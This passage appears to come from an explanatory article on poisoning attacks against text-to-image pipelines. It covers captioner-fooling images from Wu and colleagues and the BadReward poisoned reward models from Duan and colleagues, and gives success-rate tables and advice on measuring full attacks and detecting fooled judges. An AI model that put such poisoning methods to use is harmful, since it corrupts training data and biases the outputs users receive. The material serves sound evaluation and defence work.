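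A researcher can look for the problem by slightly resizing or recompressing the generated images and scoring them again. Wu and colleagues found that simple transformations disrupted most of their altered images, although an attacker can design changes that survive. If the scores drop sharply while the pictures look the same to people, the judge was probably responding to something other than the visible content. Stable scores are weaker evidence that the problem is absent, so it still helps to use an unrelated judge and have people inspect a random sample.

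### Poisoned captions and rewards are not poisoned images

Some attacks have several steps, and a high success rate at one step may not carry over to the generated images. Companies often use captioning models to describe the pictures they collect for training. Wu and colleagues exploit this by altering pictures of statues so that the captioner calls them cats. An image generator trained on these pictures and captions then draws statues when someone asks for cats.

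The paper reports success rates of over 73% against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft. These rates measure how often the services gave altered images the wrong caption, not the share of generated images that changed. For the open captioning models, the paper counts a caption as wrong only if it names the attacker's intended subject, doesn't name the real one, and is closer to the intended subject's picture by CLIP similarity.

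The success rates for generated images don't measure the complete attack, because they come from separate tests that assume the captioning step has succeeded. In the main tests, a quarter of the 12,500 training images were mislabelled, with 125 for each of 25 concepts. The team chose these only from images that had already received the wrong caption. CLIP then failed to recognise the requested concept in 88–98% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images, compared with about 9% for a clean model. With one combination of dataset and captioner, the rates were 94% for Stable Diffusion XL and 99% for FLUX.

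Multiplying the two rates would also be wrong. If 73% of altered images get the wrong caption, an attacker who submits 125 gets about 91 useful poison images. That may be plenty, because 25 mislabelled images per concept were enough for a success rate above 60%. So the final rate could be higher than 73%. To measure the complete attack, researchers should submit a fixed number of altered images, keep whatever captions the service returns, train the generator, and judge its output.

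BadReward shows that an attack's measured success can differ greatly between two steps. Duan and colleagues first measured how often a poisoned reward model scored an image with the target higher than one without it. They then used a poisoned reward model to train image generators and counted how often the target appeared. The table gives both results for Flow-GRPO, a training method that generates images, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring kinds of image more likely.

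| Prompt topic and target | Reward prefers target (CLIP-based / ImageReward) | Target appears, Stable Diffusion XL | Target appears, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident: blood | 97.6% / 89.8% | 60.9% | 92.6% |
| Attractive lady: black skin | 96.8% / 98.4% | 52.4% | 67.6% |
| CEO: bald | 95.3% / 94.5% | 62.5% | 64.8% |
| Fruit: strawberry | 100% / 98.4% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| Cat: anime style | 91.4% / 88.3% | 53.1% | 1.95% |
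| Old: eyeglasses | 89.8% / 89.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% |

The reward models preferred anime cats about as often as eyeglasses, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 learned to generate only the eyeglasses. Duan and colleagues think this is because the training method can reinforce only what the generator already produces occasionally. Before the attack, none of Stable Diffusion 3.5's 256 test images of cats was in anime style. Stable Diffusion XL generated anime cats 3.9% of the time before the attack and 53.1% afterward.
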